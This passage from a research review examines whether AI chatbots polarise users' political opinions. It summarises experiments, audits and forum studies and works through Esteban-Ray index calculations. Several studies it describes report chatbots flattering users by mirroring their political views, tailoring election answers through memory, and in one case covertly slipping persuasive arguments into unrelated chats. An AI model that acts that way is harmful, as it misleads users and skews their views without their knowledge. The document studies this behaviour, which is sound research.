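*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closest to testing a whole user base. The study recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The topics covered 65 proposals, such as a wealth tax, identity checks for voters and rules on how human-like chatbots should be. The only instruction to the models was to keep their names secret, so they behaved much as they would for a user who had not customised them.

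Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which lasted ten minutes on average. About a quarter, the control group, talked about travel instead. Half the topics concerned chatbots, so using one for any purpose might have shifted opinions. The control group let Hewitt and colleagues check for this.

The experiment was meant to compare chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Earlier polls had covered the same proposals, and those that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations too. The travel group showed no such pattern.

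The polls had lowered the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of spread, by 0.13, whereas the chatbot conversations raised it by 0.11 for questions about American politics and by 0.10 for questions about chatbots. The partisan gap had narrowed by 0.31 in the polls, but it widened by 0.03 after the chatbot conversations.

A rise of 0.10 in the standard deviation can accompany very different changes in the index. In the table, half of the population starts at 3 and half at 7, and alpha is 1.

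| Change in opinions | Standard deviation | Esteban-Ray index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Everyone moves 0.1 steps outwards | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| 2% of each camp jumps to the nearest end of the scale | 2.10 | 0.99 |
| 8% of each camp moves one step outwards | 2.10 | 0.89 |

When opinions are recorded in whole numbers, a small rise in spread means that some people moved at least one full step while others stayed where they were. The Esteban-Ray index probably fell if those who moved left large groups for more extreme positions, and probably rose if they left the middle to join existing groups.

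It is also uncertain whether the conversations caused the rise. The increase from before to after was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference between this increase and the change in the travel group was not (p = 0.07). If the topic of conversation did not affect spread, a difference at least this large would still appear about 7 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of an effect. The lack of significance does not show that there was no effect, because each topic had only about 85 people in the travel group and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

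The partisan gap is easier to interpret. It changed by 0.03 (p = 0.71), which implies a margin of error of about 0.16 in either direction. The chatbots therefore did not bring the parties together as the polls had, but they could have widened the gap slightly. Suppose opinions on a proposal have a standard deviation of 3 and the parties' averages are two steps apart. If conversations stretched all opinions outwards until the standard deviation rose by 0.11, the gap would grow by only 0.07, too little for this experiment to detect.

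Camps can also form without a change in the parties' averages, and the experiment's results allow for a good deal of such movement. About 44 per cent of those who discussed their assigned topic said the chatbot had changed their views, and individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 steps in either direction on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Much of this movement must have cancelled out. Some of it may be noise, since people rarely answer the same question identically twice.

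Hewitt and colleagues published a chart of the shares of opponents (0 to 3), moderates (4 to 6) and supporters (7 to 10) for each proposal before and after the conversation. These three bins would show whether the middle shrank, but not whether opponents and supporters became more extreme within their bins. The data are also public, so researchers could compute the full index for this sample from individual ratings.

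### Chatbots told to agree

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have kept the chatbots from reducing disagreement as the polls did, but they did not test this. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied sycophancy directly in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's, and it had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the chat. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people,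 GPT-5 and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot increased attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The samples contained similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so it is plausible that people on both sides became more extreme. If each side moved outwards by 2.68 points on a 100-point scale, their averages would be about five points further apart, or half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. That is a modest change, though it followed a single short conversation.

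Rathje and colleagues had expected the chatbot without special instructions to increase extremity too, but it had no significant effect. This result is the most relevant to deployed assistants, because few users tell an assistant to validate everything they believe. Conlon and Schwardmann also summarise the research as finding that standard models have no effect.

The experiment counts against the simplest version of the fear, that any chat with a standard assistant noticeably hardens a user's political views. It doesn't show whether people are gathering into two camps, because average extremity can stay the same while that happens. The non-significant result is also compatible with a small effect, which could matter if people have many conversations.

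A third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which part of sycophancy changes opinions. It used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and the chatbots had instructions in every condition. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only validated or challenged the participant. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts.

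This fits the earlier point that agreement makes people's opinions more extreme only if it gives them something beyond their own view. It also supports an assumption in the model by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot can mislead users by choosing which true evidence to mention.

Validation instead made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeing ones. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, so people who receive one-sided facts may not realise they should discount those facts.

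Calculating the index would require each participant's ratings of one issue before and after the chat, not just the average change in extremity.

### A sycophantic chatbot that narrowed the gap

Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a measurably sycophantic chatbot can bring people's decisions closer together. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest, how much to give a stranger, or how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes but cause inflation. In the chat conditions, they talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes.

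On average, 62 per cent of the considerations that the default chatbot raised favoured the participant's initial leaning, and it agreed with participants more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a chat than without one. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in ten tasks, while only one task showed a comparable widening.

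Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would move the two sides' opinions further apart.

A second version of the chatbot had instructions to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. The gap narrowed less with this version than with the default chatbot, so the extra sycophancy had an effect. But even this version did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chat (p = 0.34).

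Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence mainly to information. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more objective facts and when opposing arguments made up a larger share of its replies. Even a slanted reply can include a consideration that the user had missed. Users who expect flattery can also allow for it, which may explain why people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than others. Convergence was not associated with how long participants chatted, which suggests that extra time to think did not cause it.

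Differences between the two experiments could explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Rathje and colleagues. Rathje and colleagues found greater extremity only when they told the chatbot to validate people's views, and they chose issues on which Americans already hold firm opinions. Someone deciding how to split an investment may learn a lot from three minutes of advice, but a person who has argued about abortion for years has probably heard most of the arguments and may take more notice of which side the chatbot is on. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, or between subjective tasks and those with a correct answer, but only a few of their tasks resembled a political dispute.

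Because their measure compares averages, it does not show whether individual choices became more tightly clustered within each group.

### Chatbots that challenge the user

Researchers have also designed chatbots to reduce polarisation, usually by having them disagree with the user. These experiments show that chatbots don't always entrench people, but the experiments often measure feelings and perceptions instead of positions on an issue.

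Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose an issue and describe their position on it. Each participant then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of their own party or of the other one. The researchers separately varied whether the chatbot agreed with the participant, which created some pairings that are less common in real conversations, such as a Republican chatbot that agrees with a Democrat.

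Before the chat, participants felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. The table shows how three of the chatbots changed this gap and the distance participants perceived between the parties on the chosen issue. All changes are relative to a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Affective polarisation | Perceived gap between parties |
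|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | No comparable reduction |

The first two chatbots reduced affective polarisation in different ways. The disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party mainly made people cooler towards their own side, whereas the agreeing chatbot from the other party mainly made them warmer towards opponents. The effect of the third chatbot disappeared when Kim and colleagues restricted the analysis to people who had correctly identified its position.

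None of the chatbots significantly changed how strongly people held their own positions. The experiment therefore illustrates the difference between affective polarisation and the distribution of opinions, because it detected a change in people's feelings but not in the distribution. Most of the effects on feelings and perceptions had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later. However, people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw a larger distance between their own view and their party's.

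The experiment had no group without a political chat, so it cannot show whether the agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party made people more hostile than they would otherwise have been. Of the four chatbots, that one was the closest to a sycophantic assistant. Even the raw data would not give a useful Esteban-Ray index of opinion, because participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own statement. A supporter and an opponent of the same policy could both answer "strongly agree". A common scale would require everyone to rate the same proposal.

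Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, did find that people's opinions on the issues themselves changed. In two preregistered experiments, 1,035 people in the United States talked in real time with chatbots that opposed their most polarised political positions. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* lists the topics as gun regulation, Ukraine, energy policy and the budget deficit.

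The chatbots disagreed in three styles. One was blunt, and another hedged its claims and acknowledged the participant's view. The third did what the second did, but also asked questions and paraphrased what the participant had said. People who talked to the third chatbot became less extreme on the issue and less negative about those who disagreed with them. They were also more willing to talk to human opponents afterwards, even though they knew they had been talking to an AI.

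Starting with each person's most polarised position raises a statistical problem, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a slightly milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Comparing the three styles avoids this, since the tendency affects all the groups equally. The positions sampled also differ from those of a user base, in which many people would be near the middle of any given issue. A chatbot that moves committed people towards the middle could affect undecided people quite differently.

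The index can rise even when opinions become less extreme on average, because people may cluster at moderate positions. The preprint *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI* (2026) links to a repository on the Open Science Framework. Calculating the index for one of the study's four topics would require the individual ratings on that topic, including those of people who did not hold a strong view.

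In a smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) assigned 83 participants to a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or presented both sides, and then had them discuss the same topic with a human partner. Participants who had talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more. Those who had talked to the supportive one used more agreeable language with their human partners.

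The experiment had fewer than 30 people per chatbot, so it gives only a rough idea of any effect, and an index computed from so few opinions would depend heavily on a handful of people. But unlike the other experiments, it tests whether an effect of a private chat lasts after the user interacts with someone else.

### When the chatbot changes its position

A chatbot told to disagree with a user may not keep disagreeing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much the user and the chatbot each changed position during a debate. They recruited 266 people in the United States and gave each of them one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. GPT-4o argued against the participant's initial position for at least ten minutes. In one version, it also received the participant's background, general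 opinions and initial argument. A control group read a fixed opposing statement and could search the web.

The table gives the average change in either direction on a five-point scale. The researchers measured the chatbot's position at the end by prompting it to rate its agreement in light of the conversation.

| Condition | Change in the person's opinion | Change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
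| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated the standard chatbot changed their ratings by only 0.12 points more than those who read the fixed statement, and people who debated the personalised chatbot changed theirs by 0.18 points more. The chatbots' own positions changed considerably more than people's did. In most debates the two sides ended closer together than they began. Among these debates, the standard chatbot moved more than the person in 44 and less in 22, while the personalised chatbot moved more in 45 and less in 14.

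So users' conversations can diverge even when their opinions don't. Suppose an assistant gives everyone the same balanced first answer about the driving charge, then shifts towards each user's view. By the end, an opponent and a supporter will have read different arguments. Whether their opinions then diverge depends on whether the later replies contain new, one-sided facts, as they did in the chats that increased extremity in the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues.

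The study can't show this directly, because its chatbots began on the opposite side and its measure of change ignores direction. A person who moved one point towards the chatbot counts the same as one who moved one point away. Jiang and colleagues promise to release their data publicly, which would show the direction of each change. But the 266 people were spread over 50 topics, and about five people per topic is too few for a usable opinion distribution on any single controversy.

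### The same push for everyone

An AI system can also change users' opinions without adapting to what they already think. Song and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. The writers became more likely to adopt that side's view. If such a tool moved all its users the same distance in the same direction, the index would not change, unless some users reached the end of the scale.

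The people furthest from the position a chatbot favours have the most room to move towards it. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report on a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale.

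Suppose two equal camps stand at 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. A one-sided chatbot moves the camp at 3 about 0.4 points towards the camp at 7, which already agrees with the chatbot and stays put. The index falls from 1.00 to 0.90, so the population is less polarised by this measure, even though the chatbot has influenced the political opinions of half of it.

The outcome would be different if people chose the chatbot that favoured their own candidate. Each camp would then hear only arguments for its own side, and the two might move apart. A single sycophantic assistant could create the same situation by arguing for each candidate to that candidate's supporters. The average effect of a persuasive chatbot on people who oppose its candidate therefore gives little indication of how opinions will change across a user base, because that depends on which arguments reach which users.

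### What a single assigned conversation leaves out

Most of these experiments measured opinions immediately after one conversation. Someone who uses an assistant for a year may have hundreds, and the total effect depends on how much of each change lasts until the next one. Suppose every conversation moves a user 0.1 steps outwards, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the following conversation. Over time, the shift just after each conversation levels off at:

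0.1 / (1 − r)

If half of the shift survives, the user ends up 0.2 steps further out, and if nine-tenths survives, a full step. An experiment with one conversation can estimate the 0.1-step shift but not r, the fraction that survives.

A follow-up survey helps only partly, because it can miss the effect of repeated conversations. If a shift loses a tenth of its size each day, about 4 per cent of it remains after a month, and a survey like the one by Kim and colleagues would probably not detect it. But a user who had a similar conversation every day would stay about a step further out. The formula also assumes that every conversation has the same effect, whereas people might tire of flattery, learn to discount it or come to rely on it. An experiment would need repeated conversations to show which of these happens.

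Random assignment also differs from ordinary use because it gives people chatbots they might never have chosen. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeing ones, so the people most exposed to agreement may be those who seek it out. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an already agreeable chatbot more sycophantic made it less useful and less enjoyable to participants. The two results are compatible if people dislike being challenged but also dislike obvious flattery. Neither shows how a large number of users would divide among assistants, or among different ways of using the same one.

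An assigned chatbot also has no earlier conversations with the participant to draw on, although Jiang and colleagues did give theirs a questionnaire about the participant. An assistant with memory might learn over several months which arguments a user likes to hear, and a ten-minute chat cannot reproduce that.

Participants may also guess what researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to fit. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment on political argument with a chatbot, the researchers tried to prevent this by telling participants they were contributing opinions to train AI, and revealed the real purpose only after collecting the data. Kim and colleagues similarly presented their follow-up survey as an unrelated study.

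Finally, participants in these experiments discuss an assigned topic, so the average effect describes a population in which everyone discusses that topic with a chatbot. If only 5 per cent of an assistant's users ever raised gun control, and their extremity increased by the 2.68 points found for the sycophantic chatbot, average extremity across all users would rise by 0.13 points.

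## Audits and records of chatbots in use

Outside experiments, people choose whether to discuss topics such as gun control with an assistant. Researchers have studied this everyday use by auditing the answers that real products give and by collecting what users post in public. These sources show what users were told and what they were willing to say publicly, but not what they believe. An Esteban-Ray index of political opinion is calculated from people's beliefs, so these sources don't provide the data for one.

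### Election questions with memory on and off

In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) audited ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 American users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, in the last days before the midterm elections, the users installed a browser extension that put questions to ChatGPT for them. The questions covered candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs, local election news and whom to vote for.

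The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answer differently every time, so comparing the two answers without memory shows how much slant varies by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory had been on.

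An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or about 0.1 points on the judges' scale, which spans six points. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05). If the shift was the same size on both sides, memory moved the answers for Democrats and Republicans about 0.17 points apart.

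ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. CITP found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so the slant in the answers seems to come from what they emphasised. CITP says the analysis is preliminary and the figures may change.

The audit's main strength is that ChatGPT drew on whatever it had actually stored about each person. But the audit measured only ChatGPT's answers. CITP asked participants about their party and ideology beforehand, but it hasn't published any results on whether their opinions changed. Because the extension chose the questions, the audit also doesn't show how often these people would have asked ChatGPT about the election.

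### Answers to invented users

Auditors who simulate users can change a user's politics and keep everything else the same. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five characters, ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in confrontational, curious and sympathetic versions. The characters argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and never stated their ideology.

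*AI Pandering* found that the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. Depending on the character, they also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

One measure of agreement relies on the characters' own judgement. They had to try to persuade the chatbot, then end the chat with one codeword if they had succeeded and another if they thought they never would. By this measure, ChatGPT agreed in 50 to 98 per cent of conversations, depending on the character and the tone. Every character except the centrist got the least agreement when confrontational. ChatGPT may have resisted hostile users more, or the hostile characters may have been slower to conclude that they had persuaded it.

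Bisbee and colleagues found that Grok recommended conservative authors to the most conservative character more than 90 per cent of the time, and to the most liberal character less than 4 per cent of the time. ChatGPT's book recommendations varied less with the characters' politics. The researchers could classify the author's politics for only about half of all recommendations.

In an earlier and much smaller study, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used three new ChatGPT accounts. They gave ChatGPT either liberal or conservative views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, through its memory or through custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects.

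When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT told the user with conservative instructions to strengthen families and communities, innovate without overregulation and secure borders. It suggested universal education, climate action and human rights to the user with liberal instructions. Its answers about recent scientific developments and the effects of climate change hardly differed between the two users.

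Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured what share of the distinct words in two answers appeared in both. With memory, answers for the liberal and conservative users shared 24 per cent of their words on average. But the conservative user's answers with memory and with custom instructions shared only 23 per cent, so word overlap can't distinguish political tailoring from ordinary variation. CITP accounted for that variation by repeating each question under the same settings. The differences in content are stronger evidence of tailoring, though they come from a handful of answers.

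Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used 7,500 conversations and six systems. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed through small talk. They then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. The systems handled abortion in very different ways:

| System | Response to users asking about abortion |
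|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Answered and mirrored every kind of user |
| Google's Gemma | Refused to take a position with anyone |
| Anthropic's Claude | Answered 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without adopting their views |
| xAI's Grok | Accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |

Five of the six systems held the same position on climate change and Nazism for every user. All six accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which Timoneda included as a question with nothing at stake. Since all six are able to accommodate users, the restraint on other topics reflects how developers built the systems.

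These results make it hard to generalise from one assistant to another, or even from one version to the next. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated liberals, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Surveys of Grok's users in January and December might therefore measure the effects of two different policies.

GPT's mirroring in this audit also looks much stronger than the slant CITP found in ChatGPT, possibly because the conversations differed. Timoneda's users revealed their politics minutes before asking and then demanded a position, whereas many of CITP's questions were requests for information, and ChatGPT had to draw on its memory. An assistant might tailor its answers much more to someone who argues with it than to someone who looks something up.

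### Partisan words in real conversations

Bisbee and colleagues checked their results against WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who used a free ChatGPT interface and agreed to have their chats logged. They counted partisan terms, such as the conservative "illegal immigrant" and the liberal "undocumented worker", and scored both the user and ChatGPT from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They left out users who had asked for a particular political perspective, because ChatGPT would just have been following instructions.

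Across 7,674 political conversations, ChatGPT's score was on average 0.32 points higher for each additional point in the user's score. The figure barely changed when Bisbee and colleagues compared conversations on the same topic. ChatGPT never replied with mostly conservative terms in a conversation where the user used mostly liberal ones.

This evidence comes from real users, but it concerns vocabulary. If someone asks whether voter fraud decided an election, ChatGPT will probably repeat "voter fraud" even if its answer is no. The users' scores are also an unreliable measure of their politics. Many users with several chats in the logs switched sides between chats, and Bisbee and colleagues found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative. The chats were also with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

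### Why tailored answers are only a possible cause

These audits show that some assistants give different answers to left-wing and right-wing users. They don't measure whether users ask about politics, take notice of the answers, shift in opposite directions, gather into camps or keep their new opinions. All of this would have to happen for the different answers to polarise a user base.

Evidence that a chatbot's answers lean towards its users doesn't establish whether the answers push people apart or draw them together, because an answer can lean towards a user and still be more moderate than that user. In the earlier example of replies at different distances, such answers brought the camps together, but more slowly than identical replies from the centre did.

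The ChatGPT vocabulary scores fit that pattern, since ChatGPT leaned the user's way about a third as far as the user did. Noise in the users' scores probably makes the true figure higher. But users might treat even mild agreement as independent evidence that they are right, as in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, and the same answers would then push their opinions further apart. Only measuring users' opinions can distinguish these two possibilities.

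One field experiment did take that measurement during ordinary use, though it tested deliberate persuasion rather than tailoring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot slipped arguments about universal basic income into conversations on other subjects. The researchers suggest that a passing mention is much less persuasive than the long, fact-filled conversations of survey experiments, and note that many people avoid political content when they can. Both factors would also limit the effect of tailored answers.

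### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

People also use chatbots to write text for others to read. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and used the same months a year earlier to allow for seasonal changes.

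Wang and colleagues score political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on whether a comment uses phrases that Democrats or Republicans favoured in Congress in 2021. After the release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.003 points further left, relative to the year before, and comments by conservative-leaning authors moved about 0.003 points further right. Comments by neutral authors barely moved. Wang and colleagues calculate that even shifts this small would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side.

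Tone changed in the other direction, with hostility falling by about 0.004 points and toxicity by about 0.002, both on scales with a maximum of 1. Wang and colleagues describe this as lower affective polarisation, but these scores measure rudeness. People who intensely dislike the other party can still express it politely, particularly if a chatbot drafts the text.

Wang and colleagues could only estimate which comments ChatGPT had helped to write. They based the estimate on how long the comments were, how often they used the passive voice, how predictable their wording was and how an OpenAI detector of machine-written text scored them. For some analyses, they labelled comments as AI-assisted if the detector rated them among the 30 per cent least human.

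That label is weak because a fixed cut-off picks out the same share of comments however many people used ChatGPT, and these were the first three months after its release. The detector also gave the average comment only a 28.6 per cent probability of being human, although three of the four periods in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. Its scores therefore can't be real probabilities, though they may still track changes in style.

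Wang and colleagues measured the rise in polarisation by comparing all comments before and after ChatGPT's release, so the rise doesn't depend on the label. Attributing it to ChatGPT assumes that ChatGPT made that winter different from the previous one. The researchers found no similar rise when they tested false release dates three weeks, six months or a year earlier, which is evidence against the November midterms as the cause. These tests can't rule out events after the release, such as the bitter contest over the speakership of the House of Representatives in January 2023.

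Differences between authors offer some support for their explanation. Less active authors, whose style showed more signs of AI help after the release, also became more partisan. Among liberal-leaning authors, the less active ones shifted about four times as much as the active ones.

The proposed mechanism is a form of sycophancy towards the comment being answered. Replies labelled as AI-assisted leaned towards the position of the original comment, whoever had written it. This strengthened partisan language when people replied to their own side and softened it when they replied to opponents. The strengthening outweighed the softening, as Wang and colleagues had expected, because people on social media mostly interact with those who agree with them. This route to polarisation therefore depends on that tendency, unlike one-to-one conversations in which an assistant's replies go further than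 the user.

The study measured users' writing. Wang and colleagues say that more liberal comments do not mean that their authors became more liberal. A user might have let ChatGPT sharpen a reply without changing their mind about the issue. However, Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports research in which AI suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. An index computed from the comments would measure the forum's language, and researchers would need to survey the users to find out whether their opinions had also changed.

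### The claim that chatbots pull people towards the centre

John Burn-Murdoch reached the opposite conclusion in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. His article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, argued that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards expert opinion. It drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes.

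The survey respondents did not take part in any conversations with chatbots. According to a critical account by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch created simulated users with language models and told half of them what to believe, based on the survey data. They then discussed political subjects with the main chatbots. To get each user's final opinion, he averaged the initial opinion and the chatbot's reply, with these weights:

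0.8 × initial opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's reply

Under this rule, every simulated user moves towards the reply. A user at 2 who gets a reply at 5 ends up at 2.6, and no reply could have made that user ignore the chatbot or hold their opinion more firmly. The analysis assumes this movement and tests only where the replies lie, so it is evidence only that the chatbots' answers were more moderate than the simulated users' opinions.

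The size of the assumed movement is also doubtful. Burn-Murdoch cited a study in *Science* to support it, but UnHerd points out that the chatbots in that study had the task of persuading people. If the rule applied to every conversation and everyone got a reply at 5, ten conversations would shrink the distance between camps at 3 and 7 from four steps to about 0.4, but political opinions rarely change that much or that fast.

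Simulated users are less of a problem in *AI Pandering*, which uses them only to draw out chatbots' answers. Burn-Murdoch's analysis assumes that simulated users change their minds as people would, and UnHerd objects that nobody has shown this.

The finding about answers is still plausible and consistent with the audits, because replies can lean towards each user and still be closer to the centre than that user is. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) provides separate evidence that chatbots share a default position. It tested six chatbots on issues in the 2026 Swedish election and found that their texts tended towards the position of the largest party, the Social Democrats. If users accept such a default, it could bring their opinions closer together, but some users who reject it could switch to another assistant.

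Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reject the optimistic conclusion. The best support for that conclusion is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with real people, in which a mildly sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between opposing sides.

### The index applied to app reviews

In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, Hossain, Jahan and Shammo (2026) computed the Esteban-Ray index for users of deployed assistants. They applied the original formula to the star ratings in 17,012 English-language reviews of six chatbot apps from Google Play and Apple's App Store. Each rating is a group and the number of stars is the group's position, so the researchers didn't have to choose bins. They report the index for alphas of 1 and 1.6.

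| App | Reviews | One star | Five stars | Index, α = 1 | Index, α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3,594 | 33.7% | 46.3% | 0.652 | 0.372 |
| Gemini | 812 | 26.6% | 50.2% | 0.586 | 0.337 |
| ChatGPT | 1,841 | 20.7% | 62.3% | 0.582 | 0.384 |
| Claude | 5,037 | 32.3% | 40.2% | 0.565 | 0.296 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2,686 | 16.6% | 62.8% | 0.506 | 0.335 |
| DeepSeek | 3,042 | 16.7% | 55.1% | 0.467 | 0.279 |

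Hossain and colleagues write that Claude has the highest index at both alphas, but in their own figures it ranks fourth at an alpha of 1 and fifth at 1.6. Claude had the largest share of reviews with negative wording, 47.7 per cent. However, more than a quarter of its reviewers gave two, three or four stars, and ratings between the extremes lower the index.

Perplexity ranks first on the index at an alpha of 1 because its one-star and five-star groups are both large. ChatGPT overtakes it at an alpha of 1.6, which gives more weight to the size of ChatGPT's five-star group.

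The two columns also have different maximums. The constant K, which sets the units, should make the highest possible value 1, and it does when alpha is 1. At 1.6, ChatGPT's published ratings give about 0.38 without any rescaling, so K was apparently left at 1 and the maximum is about 0.66. As a share of each column's maximum, ChatGPT's score is 0.58 at both alphas. The lower figures in the last column are therefore not a sign of less polarisation.

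People with strong feelings are more likely to write a review, so reviewers are an unusual group of users. Hossain and colleagues also removed reviews of fewer than ten words, which cut two-thirds of the English-language reviews they had collected. They note that these short reviews were disproportionately praise.

The filter alone could change the index considerably. Suppose 200 people give an app one star and 800 give it five. With alpha set to 1, the index is 0.64. If the filter removes half of the one-star reviews and three-quarters of the five-star reviews, leaving 100 and 200, the index rises to 0.89. Also, all the ChatGPT reviews date from May 2026, while DeepSeek's go back to September 2025, so some of the differences between apps may reflect when people wrote their reviews.

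The ratings measure satisfaction, so even a perfect sample of users would not show their political opinions. The most negative reviews concerned advertising, trouble signing in, server failures and subscription prices. A socialist and a libertarian who both gave one star because of the adverts would fall into the same group. Dissatisfaction could change the political mix of users if those who left differed politically from those who stayed, but the reviews don't record anyone's politics.

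Polarisation in satisfaction ratings and polarisation in political opinions could even move in opposite directions. People in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred chatbots that agreed with them. If an assistant flattered its users until half of them were at 0 on the driving charge and half at 10, and all of them gave it five stars, the index would be zero for ratings and at its maximum for opinions.

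## What a test on a real user base would need

To find out whether an assistant polarises its users politically, researchers would need the users' ratings of political issues before and after months of ordinary use, along with a comparison group. App reviews cannot show whether this polarisation occurs.

### Comparing whole arms

Suppose researchers recruit a panel, a group of people they survey repeatedly, and in January ask everyone to rate the driving charge from 0 to 10. They then divide the panel at random into two groups, or arms. The first arm gets access to the assistant or, if anyone can already use it, encouragement to use it, such as a free subscription. The second arm gets neither. People in the first arm can use the assistant for whatever they like, and in December everyone rates the charge again.

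Random assignment makes the arms alike on average at the start, so the effect of the assistant is the difference between them in December:

effect = P(assistant arm) − P(control arm)

In this example, opinions fall into groups at 2, 5 and 8, and alpha and K both equal 1.

| | At 2 | At 5 | At 8 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms, January | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.056 |
| Control arm, December | 42% | 16% | 42% | 1.123 |
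| Assistant arm, December | 45% | 10% | 45% | 1.242 |

In the assistant arm in December, each end group contributes 0.45² × (0.10 × 3 + 0.45 × 6), or 0.6075, and the middle group contributes 0.10² × (0.90 × 3), or 0.027. The total is 1.242, compared with 1.123 in the control arm, so the estimated effect is 0.119. Without a control arm, the researchers would have reported a rise of 0.186, more than a third of which would have happened anyway.

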